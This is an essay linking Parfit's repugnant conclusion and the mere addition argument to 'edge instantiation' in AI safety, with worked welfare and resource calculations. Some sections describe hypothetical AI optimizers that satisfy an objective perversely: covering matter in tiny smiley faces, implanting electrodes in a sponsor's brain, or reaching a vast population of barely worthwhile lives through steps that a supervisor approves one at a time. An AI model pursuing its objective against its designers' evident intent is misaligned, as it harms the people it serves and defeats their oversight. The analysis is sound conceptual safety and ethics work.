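# The repugnant conclusion as edge instantiation of total-welfare objectives

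## Total welfare, the repugnant conclusion and edge instantiation

In population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people, the repugnant conclusion is the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit named it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It follows from the simple and rather attractive idea that a world is better the more total welfare it contains. Edge instantiation is a newer term from research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). It describes cases where the option that scores best under an objective lies at an extreme that the objective's author would find strange or unwanted. The repugnant conclusion could become a case of edge instantiation if an agent's only instruction were to maximize total welfare, since the agent might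 fill the world with an enormous number of lives barely worth living.

### Welfare levels and the total view

A welfare level is a number for how good a life is for the one who lives it. As 

Greaves (2017) explains in *Population axiology* that writers in the field usually describe an outcome only by how many people ever live in it and the lifetime welfare level of each. Population size here counts everyone who lives in the whole of history, past and future, rather than the people alive on a given day. Other goods, such as culture or people getting what they deserve, may have value of their own, but the comparisons hold them fixed so that welfare alone makes the difference.

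The scale needs a meaningful zero because moving the zero can change which population has the higher total. Suppose one population has 10 lives at level 5 and another has 30 lives at level 1. Their totals are 50 and 30. Setting the zero 5 units lower adds 5 to every level, so the totals become 100 and 180, and the order reverses. Zero is usually set at the point where a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding, so lives above it are worth living and lives below it are bad for those who live them.

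On the total view, one population is better than another exactly when the sum of its members' welfare is higher. For a population of n lives with welfare levels w₁ to wₙ:

Total = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = n × (average welfare level)

The right-hand form shows that adding lives worth living and improving existing lives both raise the total. Parfit draws each population as a block whose width is the number of people and whose height is their quality of life, so the block's area is the total. When two outcomes contain the same number of people, ranking them by total and ranking them by average give the same order. The rankings can differ only when the numbers of people differ, so, as Greaves points out, someone can hold settled utilitarian views about fixed populations and still be undecided about variable ones.

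### Parfit's conclusion

Parfit starts with a choice that a country might face. Outcome B has twice as many people as outcome A, but they are all worse off, with more crowded schools and more pollution, for example. Their lives are still more than half as good as the lives in A, so B is better on the total view, just as two bottles that are each more than half full hold more than one full bottle. The same reasoning favours C, a larger and worse-off population, over B, and the series continues to Z, an enormous population whose members have lives only just worth living.

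His general statement is that for any possible population of ten billion or more people, all with a very high quality of life, one can imagine a far larger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

Ten billion lives at a welfare level of 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. Exceeding that total takes more than a trillion lives at a level of 1, or more than 100 trillion at a level of 0.01. In general, n lives at level ε have a higher total than N lives at level h whenever n > N × h / ε, so for any ε above zero, some number of lives is enough.

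That last step assumes welfare adds up like ordinary numbers, so that enough small amounts exceed any large one. Some philosophers deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes a view on which no quantity of "muzak and potatoes" could make up for losing the best things in life, and Parfit later suggested a similar view.

People easily misunderstand what a barely worthwhile life is like. Parfit distinguishes a life whose ecstasies just outweigh its agonies from one that is uniformly drab, and asks readers to imagine the second. Neither is a life of net misery. A vast population of miserable people would have a hugely negative total, so on the total view it would be worse than an empty world. In the comments under the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Population Ethics and Indeterminacy*, a reader complains that people outside philosophy often miss this and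 talk as though the view recommended trillions of unhappy people. Theron Pummer, who wrote the post, agrees that the misunderstanding is common, but suspects that most people would find the conclusion implausible even if they imagined the right lives.

Parfit found the repugnant conclusion very hard to accept, but there are arguments for it that don't assume the total view. One begins with the seemingly harmless step of adding lives worth living to a world without affecting anyone else. The Stanford entry sorts the replies into eight kinds, the last of which is to accept the conclusion. Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that no plausible theory avoids the conclusion, so avoiding it should not be a test of a theory.

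### Edge instantiation

Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, a page by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from the fact that the best-scoring solution to many optimization problems sits at the edge of the range of possible solutions. If someone wants an outcome X and writes a scoring rule that seems to give X a high score, the highest-scoring option may be a very unnatural instance of X, or not X at all. Yudkowsky hypothesizes that this would happen with most of the objectives people might try to write down or teach to an advanced agent, and that the obvious patches would fail.

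One of the page's examples comes from Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile. They would learn the goal from pictures of smiling people, and Hibbard hoped that the smiles would bring happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful agent with this goal would cover everything within its reach in molecule-sized smiley faces. The agent's score rises with the number of faces. Because matter is limited and the score sets no minimum size, the agent makes each face as small as possible. The page credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained features to extreme values. The problem therefore comes from maximization as well as from the vagueness of the word "smile". A maximizer always picks an extreme case, while an agent choosing at random among all the things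 that might count as smiles could pick any of them.

Yudkowsky treats edge instantiation as a special case of the unforeseen maximum, which he treats as a special case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. In a perverse instantiation, an AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. An excerpt from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money. Once it is capable enough, it puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. An AI can act this way without having misunderstood anyone. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 12* (2014), explains that a machine whose goal is smiles may pursue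 them even though it knows perfectly well that its programmers meant something else.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* sets out how a well-meaning author arrives at such a result. Write U for the objective the author gives the agent and V for what the author actually cares about. The author thinks through some options, finds that π₁ scores best on U, sees that π₁ is also good by the standard of V, and concludes that an agent maximizing U will do good. The agent, however, searches a wider set of options. That set contains some π₀ the author never considered, with

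E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]

where E[U | π] is the score to expect if the agent follows π. If π₀ is much worse than π₁ by the standard of V, the author has a problem. Edge instantiation adds a prediction about where π₀ will lie, namely somewhere strange and extreme.

Total welfare fits this scheme. Let U be total welfare, and suppose the author considered only futures similar to the present, but with more people who are healthier and richer. The best of these, π₁, is a large and flourishing civilization. If a feasible π₀ has vastly more lives, each with welfare close to zero, and a higher total, the agent chooses π₀.

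The likeness to the smiley faces is imperfect. Shrinking the faces didn't lower the score because size didn't count toward it, but welfare does count toward the total, so a life at 50 adds as much as fifty lives at 1. An agent that halves everyone's welfare level increases the total only if it more than doubles the number of lives. Whether it can do that depends on resources and technology, which the definition of the total view does not cover.

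### Ranking populations and choosing one

It helps, then, to distinguish three questions: which of two populations is better, which feasible population is best, and what an agent acting on the answer would do. The invented figures below show how the answers can differ.

| Population | Lives | Welfare level | Total welfare | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion | Yes |
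| B | 20 billion | 60 | 1.2 trillion | Yes |
| Crowded | 300 billion | 1 | 0.3 trillion | Yes |
| Z | 2 trillion | 1 | 2 trillion | No |

On the total view, Z is the best of the four populations. Among those that resources allow, the best is B, whose members live well, and the worst is the crowded population. Someone could fully accept the repugnant conclusion and still aim for B in this example.

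Parfit acknowledged that although A and B could be real alternatives, nobody could in practice face a choice between A and Z, because a finite stock of resources would not yield the greatest sum of happiness if spread over an enormous population of barely worthwhile lives. He explained in an endnote that it takes a large amount of resources to bring each person even to the point where life begins to be worth living. He did not think this rescued the total view, because Z is only technically impossible. Different assumptions about resources would make it possible, and anyone can imagine a barely worthwhile life and then a great many of them. Pummer argues similarly in the comments under the Oxford post that a theory people apply to real trade-offs between numbers and quality can be tested on an imaginary one.

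The range of populations that human governments could bring about is narrow. Budolfson and Spears compare the United Nations' main projection with a path on which fertility and mortality move immediately to replacement levels, a far faster change than any real policy could produce. On that path, the world's population in 2050 would be about 9 billion instead of 10 billion. An agent able to design populations from scratch would have a much wider range, and a more powerful search would cover more of it.

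What an agent does also depends on how it uses the ranking. Greaves notes that a ranking of outcomes does not settle what anyone ought to do. Most moral theories allow constraints on how people may pursue the good, and some freedom to pursue their own projects instead. Someone can believe that an extra happy life makes the world better and still deny that couples have a duty to have more children. A total-welfare optimizer, by definition, has no such limits. It finds the feasible option with the highest total and brings it about. Parfit's statement includes "if other things are equal", which sets aside rights, promises and justice so that welfare can be compared alone. The optimizer's objective has no term for them, so they affect its choice only where they affect somebody's welfare.

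### What the author meant

A surprising outcome is not necessarily a case of edge instantiation, because that depends on what the objective's designers wanted. Wolf-Brenner (2021), in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. Its 37th move in the second game astonished both Sedol and the program's designers. The designers had not intended that particular move, but they had intended the program to win at Go by the rules, and the move served that aim. Wolf-Brenner suspects that talk of perverse instantiation confuses "unintended" with "unanticipated". Yudkowsky's page lists a related assumption, that human values are complex. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring strategy would be what people wanted, however odd it looked.

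The total view can be stated in one line, and some philosophers accept it. Suppose an optimizer chooses a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living. Whether this is edge instantiation depends on what the objective's author meant. If she used "total welfare" as shorthand for a flourishing civilization, it is, because the outcome maximizes the score without producing that civilization. If she accepts the total view, it is not, because the outcome is the best feasible one by her own standard, even if it surprises her as AlphaGo's move 37 surprised its designers.

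## How mere addition leads to a vast population of barely worthwhile lives

Parfit (1986) argues in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* that choosing an objective other than total welfare is not enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Three judgements that most people make about smaller and less alarming cases also lead to it.

### Two steps, repeated

World A contains 10 lives at welfare level 100. World A+ contains the same 10 lives at 100 and another 10 at level 20. The extra lives are worth living, and they leave the first ten people no worse off. Adding such lives is called mere addition, and it seems to make the world no worse.

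In B, the same 20 people as in A+ all live at level 65. Compared with A+, ten of them have lost 35 units each and the other ten have gained 45 each. Total welfare is 1,300 instead of 1,200, and everyone is equally well off, so B seems better than A+. But if B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B can't be worse than A, even though everyone in B has about a third less welfare than the people in A.

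The next round starts from B, adds 20 lives at level 13, and then brings everyone to 42.25. Further rounds can follow in the same way. Each one doubles the number of lives and multiplies their welfare level by 0.65, so total welfare grows by 30 percent.

| Rounds completed | Lives | Welfare level | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 65 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 40 | 42.25 | 1,690 |
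| 5 | 320 | 11.6 | 3,713 |
| 11 | 20,480 | 0.88 | 17,922 |
| 20 | 10,485,760 | 0.018 | 190,050 |

The welfare level never reaches zero, but enough rounds will bring it as close as anyone likes.

Parfit sets his own version in a past century, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, so that the inequality in A+ involves no injustice. In A+, one group lives in Europe, Asia and Africa, and a worse-off group lives in the Americas. In A, the Americas are empty. Parfit thinks few could honestly say that it would have been better if the people in the Americas had never existed. They also can't easily say that they have no view on such questions, because everyone would agree that A is better than a world in which the extra people are innocent, tortured and long to die.

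The argument may seem like a trick, because the original group has lost a good deal by the time the world becomes B. Parfit answers by supposing that A+ is how the world actually was and that A was only ever a possibility. We can then ask whether it would have been better if the worse-off group had never lived and, separately, whether changing from A+ to B would have been an improvement. Neither question depends on the better-off group having been there first.

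### The premises

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Mere addition does not make a world worse.
2. Of two populations of the same size, one with a higher total and a perfectly equal distribution is better.
3. "Better than" is transitive: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

These conditions are enough for one round but perhaps not for twenty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds the condition that any two populations can be compared, because without it "not worse than" may not be transitive. Parfit's *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016) gives an example about careers. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet the first writing career is clearly worse than the second.

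The difficulty disappears if the original ten people also rise from 100 to 101 in A+. Everyone from A is then better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so A+ seems better than A, not just no worse. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, calls this benign addition, and his example arrives at barely worthwhile lives after one round of adding people and equalizing welfare. In the first world, one million people live at level 100. In the second, they live at 101, alongside 99 million others at level 1. In the third, all 100 million live at level 3. Total welfare rises from 100 million to 200 million to 300 million. Since each change is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the third world is better than the first.

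### Why the route matters

Someone who already holds the total view doesn't need this argument, because multiplying population size by average welfare shows that some Z is better than A. The argument matters for everyone else, because any objective that accepts benign addition and the other two premises must rank some Z above A, whatever else it values.

Prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, is an example. As *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* explains, prioritarians can rank Z above A because Z has the larger weighted sum of happiness. Suppose a designer worries that an agent will neglect the badly off, and so scores each life by the square root of its welfare level. A then scores 100, A+ about 145 and B about 161. This precaution makes the repugnant conclusion easier to reach, because it takes only 101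 lives at level 1 to beat A, compared with more than 1,000 on the total view.

The route also matters because an agent might follow it. An agent that improves the world one step at a time compares each possible next world only with the present one, so it never has to compare A with Z. If benign additions and levellings are always available, it accepts every one of them and ends at Z. A supervisor who shares the premises and reviews each step separately will have no reason to veto any of them. Limited resources may put many of the steps out of reach. Parfit says that people should suspect arguments that lead them to ignore the combined effect of many small differences, and he compares such arguments to pollution, where each act seems too slight to be wrong. He meant this as a reason to doubt the argument for the repugnant conclusion, but it is also a reason to doubt that approving each of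 an agent's steps amounts to approving the outcome.

### From humans to oysters

The premises concern welfare levels, so the lives need not be human. O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, starts with a million happy humans. Two million chimpanzees, each more than half as happy as each human, have a higher total welfare. Four million dogs, each more than half as happy as each chimpanzee, have a higher total still. The sequence could continue to oysters with lives barely worth living. If each oyster has a millionth of the welfare of each human, more than a trillion oysters have a higher total than the million humans.

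O'Brien's species and numbers are only illustrative, so nobody has to believe that a dog has half the welfare of a chimpanzee. He also suggests making the change more gradual by including human ancestors such as *Homo erectus*. Parfit had made much the same point in 2016, using a continuum that runs from human beings back through their ancestors to some of the earliest sentient animals. If a large enough gain in numbers can always make up for a slight loss in the quality of lives, then a vast number of those animals would be better than many humans living the best possible human lives. The animals would need only slight pleasures, like those of cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun. Parfit called this a repugnant conclusion too.

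O'Brien's sequence compares totals directly. Nobody can level a human and a dog by giving them the same kind of life, so reaching the oysters by addition and levelling also requires assuming that replacing one being with another at the same welfare level makes the world neither better nor worse, whatever their species. O'Brien explicitly accepts this as part of rejecting speciesism. He also assumes that welfare can be compared across species, which he calls a big assumption.

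He isn't convinced that the oysters make the conclusion any harder to accept. In a thought experiment, one can make the human lives in Z as short and simple as one likes, until they differ from the oysters' lives only in species.

### Huemer's defence of the premises

Huemer accepts the repugnant conclusion and defends each of the premises that lead to it. For benign addition, he relies on the principle that if everyone who would exist in either of two worlds would rationally prefer the first for their own sake, then the first is better. In his example, the million people prefer a welfare level of 101 to one of 100, and the other 99 million would rather live at level 1 than not live at all.

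Some philosophers object that nobody can be better off for existing, since a person who never exists has no welfare level to compare with. Huemer replies that the objection makes no difference here, because the million people who exist in both worlds are better off, and so are the possible people if they count as well.

He defends the levelling premise by pointing out that levelling raises both total and average welfare. Both changes are presumably improvements, so levelling could make things worse only if equality were bad in itself, which almost nobody believes.

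He gives two arguments for transitivity. In the first, the money pump, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. She will pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to swap B for A, which is what she had at the start. The second uses four unrelated goods, where A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A. Having A and C together seems better than having B and D together, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But having B and D together also seems better than having A and C, because B is better than C and D is better than A. The two pairs can't each be better than the other.

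That leaves the intuition that Z is worse than A, which Huemer thinks people should distrust. They may be asking which world they would rather live in, without considering how many others get to live. They are also bad at adding up very small amounts. If a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick could be folded in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet.

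The paper shows how badly people can misjudge a large quantity, but Parfit denies that this is why most people reject the repugnant conclusion. They believe that no number of barely worthwhile lives would be enough, and a person can understand that belief without being able to picture a trillion of anything. His reply seems right, but it only explains what the belief is and doesn't show that the belief is more reliable than the premises it conflicts with.

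### Rejecting addition or levelling

Anyone who wants to rank A above Z has to reject at least one premise. Critical-level, average and variable-value objectives all reject mere addition. According to Parfit, a person who rejects it has to believe, without looking at the rest of the argument, that it was bad in itself that the extra people ever lived. It isn't enough to say that A+ must be worse than A because the argument otherwise leads to Z, since one could make the same objection to any of the premises.

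Parfit himself preferred to reject the levelling premise. Somewhere between A and Z the best things in life disappear, until people have only "muzak and potatoes". Suppose that one step loses Mozart's music and the next loses Haydn's. A perfectionist, in Parfit's sense, holds that losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse even if the people affected gain a great deal overall. Perfectionists have to object early in the series, while some of the best things remain, because it would be absurd to turn down great benefits for the worst off in order to save a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*. But Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, and someone else is nearly as good as Haydn. Huemer objects that a slight difference in music can't support an unlimited difference in value. Parfit admitted that perfectionism sometimes seemed crazy to him.

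Thirty years later Parfit had a more careful version. In one world, some number of people live at level 100. In another, which he calls Raised A Plus, the same number live at 101 and a million times as many live at 95. In a third, all the people in Raised A Plus live at 99. He accepts that Raised A Plus is better than the first world but denies that the third is better than Raised A Plus. In the third world the best lives are slightly worse and the other lives are better, and he thinks these differences can't be weighed precisely enough for either world to be better. He grants that this view isn't plausible in itself but thinks it is less implausible than the repugnant conclusion.

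Even if Parfit's ranking is right, an agent following it could still reach Z, which the ranking places below the world where the agent began. The agent moves to Raised A Plus because that is an improvement. It may then move to the world at 99 because the ranking doesn't place that world lower. Repeating these two moves eventually leads to Z. To avoid this, the agent would have to remember the world where it started and refuse any worse one.

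### Rejecting transitivity

Larry Temkin, the philosopher most closely associated with doubts about transitivity, asks two questions in *Rethinking the Good* (2014). The first is whether people would choose a pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone chooses the shorter, slightly stronger pain. The second is whether they would choose a very long life with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, or one with sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone chooses the extra bite, however long the lives are. But a series of small steps, each to a slightly milder and much longer pain, connects the torture to the extra bite. By the first answer, each step makes things worse, so if "better than" is transitive, the life with torture is better than the life with the extra bite, which contradicts the second answer.

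A ranking could reasonably go round in a circle if the deciding factor changed from pair to pair. In *Rethinking the Good*, a review of Temkin's book of the same title, Kraut imagines three baseball teams. The first always beats the second through better pitching, the second beats the third through better batting, and the third beats the first through better strategy. Populations might be similar, with equality deciding between B and A+ and the quality of the best lives deciding between A and B.

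A ranking like this leaves an optimizer with no best option. Suppose that, in the version where A+ lifts the original people to 101, A+ is better than A, B is better than A+, and A is better than B. Each option is then worse than one of the others. An agent could compare two options, discard the loser, and compare the winner with the third, as Temkin says people often do when choosing a car, but its choice would depend entirely on which two it compared first.

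| First comparison | Winner | Next opponent | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against A+ | A+ | B | B |
| A+ against B | B | A | A |
| A against B | A | A+ | A+ |

An agent that can keep changing the world fares even worse, because it could go from A to A+ to B and back to A indefinitely, using up resources each time. So dropping transitivity blocks the inference from the steps to Z, but the remaining comparisons don't determine what an optimizer should build.

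A milder change, weakening transitivity, may help with the original argument. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, used a program that checks logical proofs to test the mere-addition case. They confirmed that three judgements contradict one another if "better than" is transitive: A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A. They also found that the judgements are consistent if transitivity is weakened to acyclicity, which rules out only loops in which every step is an improvement. A could then be better than B, B better than A+, and A+ exactly as good as A. Neither alternative would be better than A, so an optimizer could choose A. This doesn't work with benign addition, which makes A+ better than A. Every step round the loop is then an improvement, so acyclicity rules it out.

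Temkin no longer says outright that transitivity is false, and describes his earlier claims as "too strong". He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who has to let one drop and can't decide which.

### Adding terrible lives

The post *The Very Repugnant Conclusion* describes a harsher consequence of the total view. For any world of very happy people, the total view ranks some other world higher in which a much larger number of people suffer and everyone else has a life barely worth living. For example, A, with its 10 lives at level 100, has a total of 1,000, while a world with 1,000 people at level −100 and 200,000 at level 1 has a total of 100,000.

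One reader notes in the comments that the present world, with billions of people and a great deal of suffering, looks rather like the world that ranks as better on the total view. The reader would choose it over a single happy tribe because it is more interesting and diverse, but the comparison sets such other goods aside. In reply, the reader is asked how they would feel about a world that was much bigger, sadder and blander.

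The premises about addition and levelling don't imply the very repugnant conclusion. Consider an objective that first minimizes the total amount by which lives fall below zero welfare, and uses total welfare only to break ties. It satisfies benign addition, perfect levelling and transitivity, so it still ranks Z above A. But under this objective, no number of slightly good lives can compensate for adding terrible ones. The very repugnant conclusion also requires the assumption, which the total view makes, that enough small goods can outweigh any amount of suffering.

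A total-welfare optimizer would not create terrible lives for their own sake, since each one lowers the total. It would allow them when the resources needed to prevent them could raise the total more if used elsewhere. If the same resources could either prevent one life at −100 or create 101 lives at level 1, the optimizer would create the 101 lives and allow the terrible one.

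## How large a population a total-welfare optimizer chooses with limited resources

The repugnant conclusion compares populations by their size and their members' welfare levels, without accounting for the resources each population would need. A total-welfare optimizer has limited resources, which may produce much more welfare in a population of moderate size than in a vast one. A short calculation shows how large the best population is and how well its members live.

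### The best population size

Suppose an agent has R units of resources and shares them equally among N beings of the same kind, so that each gets c = R/N. Let u(c) be the welfare level of a being who gets c units over its whole life. The agent chooses N to make this as large as possible:

Total welfare = N × u(R/N)

One more being adds its own welfare, u(c), to the total. It also needs c units of resources, which have to come from the others. If u′(c) is the welfare that one extra unit gives to someone who already has c, the others lose about c × u′(c) between them. Adding beings raises the total as long as u(c) is greater than c × u′(c), so the best population is the one where the two are equal:

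u(c) = c × u′(c)

Economists call this the Sidgwick–Meade rule, after the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the economist James Meade. Differentiating N × u(R/N) with respect to N and setting the result to zero gives the same equation.

The rule can also be shown on a graph. Since N = R/c, total welfare equals R × u(c)/c, so the agent maximizes welfare per unit of resources. With resources per being on the horizontal axis and welfare on the vertical axis, u(c)/c is the slope of a straight line from the origin to a point on the welfare curve. The agent chooses the point where this line is steepest. If the curve is smooth, the steepest line just touches it at that point, where the two have the same slope.

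No unequal division of R can produce more total welfare than giving everyone the best c, because each being contributes at most the steepest slope multiplied by the resources it gets.

The amount of resources doesn't affect which line is steepest, so an agent with twice the resources creates twice as many beings, who live as well as before. *Malthusian stagnation is efficient* (Cordoba and Liu, 2022) defends a similar result for a benevolent planner in a more complex model, where resources are fixed and parents care about their descendants.

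### Three welfare curves

In *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism*, Villalobos uses a logarithmic curve because people's self-reported happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of their income. One unit of resources makes a life neutral, so u(c) = ln c. Since c × u′(c) is always 1, total welfare is highest when ln c = 1, which gives c = e, or about 2.72. With R = 100, the best population is about 37 people at welfare level 1.

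| People | Resources each | Welfare level | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.61 | 32.2 |
| 37 | 2.70 | 0.99 | 36.8 |
| 60 | 1.67 | 0.51 | 30.6 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The crowded population of 99 has far less total welfare than the prosperous population of 10, and a population of 37 has more than either. Villalobos thought that the exact ratio depended on his using base-10 logarithms. A reader pointed out that every base gives the same answer, because changing the base multiplies everyone's welfare by the same number.

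The quality of these 37 lives is less clear. If an income of $1,000 a year made a life neutral, the best income would be about $2,700. A person with $100,000 would have a welfare level of 4.6, and each of the 37 would have about a fifth of that. Their welfare would be well above zero, but they would be poor, which might disappoint an author who had pictured a flourishing civilization. The result also depends heavily on the neutral income, which surveys of happiness don't establish. Doubling it would double the best income.

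Now suppose one unit of resources makes life neutral and each further unit adds one unit of welfare, so that u(c) = c − 1. Total welfare is then R − N. Each extra person uses one unit to reach zero welfare, and the remaining units add the same welfare whoever has them. The best population is therefore a single person with all 100 units and a welfare level of 99, which is also an extreme, at the opposite end from Z.

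The third curve is u(c) = √c, which makes total welfare √(R × N), which rises with the population. With 100 units of resources, 10,000 people at welfare level 0.1 have a total of 1,000, and a million people at level 0.01 have a total of 10,000. So the agent chooses the largest population it can create, and everyone's welfare is close to zero.

The square root leads to Z and the logarithm doesn't because the curves differ at the bottom, as readers of Villalobos's post noted. Both flatten out as resources increase, so diminishing returns don't explain the difference. On the logarithmic curve, each person needs one unit of resources just to reach zero, so a large population uses many units before anyone's welfare is positive. On the square-root curve, the first bit of resources does more good than any later one. Changing the logarithmic curve to ln(1 + c), which puts a person with nothing at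 zero, restores the preference for more people. The total then keeps rising with population towards a limit of 100. A thousand people have a total of 95.3 and ten thousand have 99.5, so the optimizer would create another 9,000 people for a gain of about 4.

Another reader applied the same reasoning to time. Suppose everyone uses resources at a constant rate, and a childhood of 10 years has no moral value. If every later year is equally good, the agent should create a few people with extremely long lives, to minimize the number of childhoods. If each later year is worth less than the one before, there is a best age for people to die. For example, if a life's welfare is the square root of the number of years after childhood, total welfare is highest when everyone dies at 20 and is replaced by someone new. If the objective has no term for rights, the agent has no reason to reject this policy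 unless it makes people's lives worse in some other way, such as by making them afraid.

### Strong curvature and low welfare

The economist Partha Dasgupta is less optimistic about what the total view recommends. The PhilEvents abstract of his lecture *Birth and Death* states that Sidgwick's utilitarianism favours large populations with low living standards when resources are finite, and that a stronger aversion to income inequality lowers the best living standard. Maskin, in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, explains that if the welfare curve is concave enough, meaning that extra consumption brings sharply diminishing returns, the best population is large and its members' welfare is positive but near zero. He reasons that raising people's consumption much above the zero-welfare point would hardly improve their lives but would greatly reduce how many people there could be.

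A living standard near the zero-welfare point and a welfare level near zero are different things. A fourth curve shows how far apart they can be:

u(c) = 1 − c^(−s)

Here s is a positive number, and a larger s makes the curve bend more sharply. Welfare is zero at c = 1, as before, but it can never exceed 1. The Sidgwick–Meade rule gives 1 − c^(−s) = s × c^(−s), so the best c is (1 + s)^(1/s), and welfare at that c is s/(1 + s).

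| s | Best resources each | People when R = 100 | Welfare level (ceiling 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.59 | 39 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 58 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.27 | 79 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 95 | 0.99 |

As the curvature increases, consumption falls towards the zero-welfare point, as Dasgupta says, but welfare rises towards its ceiling. When s is 10, people have only 27 percent more than they need for a neutral life, but they have 91 percent of the welfare that any amount of resources could give them. Maskin's explanation is right about consumption, but more consumption would hardly improve people's lives because their lives are already about as good as consumption can make them.

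Maskin's statement can still be literally true, depending on the units. Economists often divide this curve by s. When s is 10, this makes the best welfare level 0.09, which looks close to zero, but the ceiling is only 0.1. Nobody could have a life more than 1.1 times as good as the lives in the best population, whereas people in Parfit's Z could have been vastly better off.

Other curves do lead to something like Z. Suppose a life at level 1 requires 1.1 units of resources and a life at level 100 requires 200. The first yields about 0.9 units of welfare per unit of resources and the second yields 0.5, so the agent creates people at level 1. If the excellent life required 100 units, it would yield 1 and the agent would choose it instead. In general, the agent chooses barely worthwhile lives only if excellent lives exceed them by a larger factor in resources required than in welfare. The more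 resources a person needs before life begins to be worth living, the harder that condition is to meet.

Maskin also questions the usual reasons for assuming that welfare is strongly concave in resources. One is that people dislike inequality, but he argues that this attitude concerns how to combine different people's welfare, and here the agent just adds it up. The other is that people dislike risk, but the problem involves no risk, and a person's attitude to gambles needn't match how well her life goes. Welfare may still be concave for other reasons, but how sharply it bends is then a factual question about how resources affect people's welfare.

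Dasgupta's calibrated models favoured large, poor societies. A reply published in 2023 showed that, under other plausible assumptions, the total view can favour a small, wealthy society instead. This is easy to believe given the simple curves above, where replacing √c with c − 1 changes the best population from the largest possible to a single person.

### Ranking Z above A without choosing it

Some objectives that rank Z above A would never choose anything like Z from a fixed stock of resources. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources*. It multiplies average welfare by the logarithm of population size:

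Value = average welfare × ln N

Because ln N has no upper limit, a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives will outrank any population of excellent ones. On the total view, just over a trillion lives at level 1 are better than ten billion at level 100, whereas on Armstrong's objective it takes more than 10^1000 lives at level 1.

Suppose welfare is proportional to resources, so u(c) = c. The total view then ranks all population sizes equally, since halving the population doubles everyone's welfare. Armstrong's objective equals R × (ln N)/N, which is highest when N is e, or about 2.72. Since N must be a whole number, the agent creates three beings. It does so whether it has the resources of a village or of a galaxy, so this objective also leads to an extreme, in this case a tiny population.

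The result is milder with Villalobos's logarithmic welfare curve. The value is ln(R/N) × ln N, which is highest when N is the square root of R. With 100 units, the optimizer chooses ten people with ten units each, and with a trillion units, it chooses a million people with a million units each.

Mere addition can also lower the value of this objective. Ten lives at level 100 have a value of about 230, and adding ten more at level 20 reduces it to about 180. The objective therefore ranks A+ below A in the earlier example, but it still implies the repugnant conclusion.

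Schmidt (2020), in *Resources and the acceptability of the Repugnant Conclusion*, uses resources to explain why Z seems worse than A, though he thinks Z is better. On his account, Z seems repugnant because it spreads an enormous stock of resources over far too many people, and anyone who had that stock could do much better with it. But A doesn't have that stock. His argument involves two more worlds: A−, with Z's population and A's resources, and Z+, with A's population and Z's resources. The table applies Villalobos's curve to all four worlds and adds the population that would have the highest total welfare with Z's resources.

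| World | People | Resources | Welfare level | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 2.30 | 23 |
| A− | 3,000 | 100 | −3.40 | −10,204 |
| Z | 3,000 | 3,030 | 0.01 | 30 |
| Z+ | 10 | 3,030 | 5.71 | 57 |
| Best use of Z's resources | 1,115 | 3,030 | 1.00 | 1,115 |

Z has higher total welfare than A, but it needs thirty times the resources and produces less than 3 percent of the welfare those resources could produce. A total-welfare optimizer with 100 units of resources can't build Z, and one with 3,030 units would choose a different population with higher total welfare.

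Schmidt compares this to a case adapted from Parfit. A stranger is about to lose both arms. By making some personal sacrifice, you can save both arms in two minutes or one arm in one minute. It would be appalling to save one arm and spend the other minute trimming your nails. But if there are only enough medical supplies to save one arm, saving it may well be the best thing to do. Similarly, he thinks people see that Z is a terrible choice for someone who could have Z+ and wrongly conclude that Z is worse than A.

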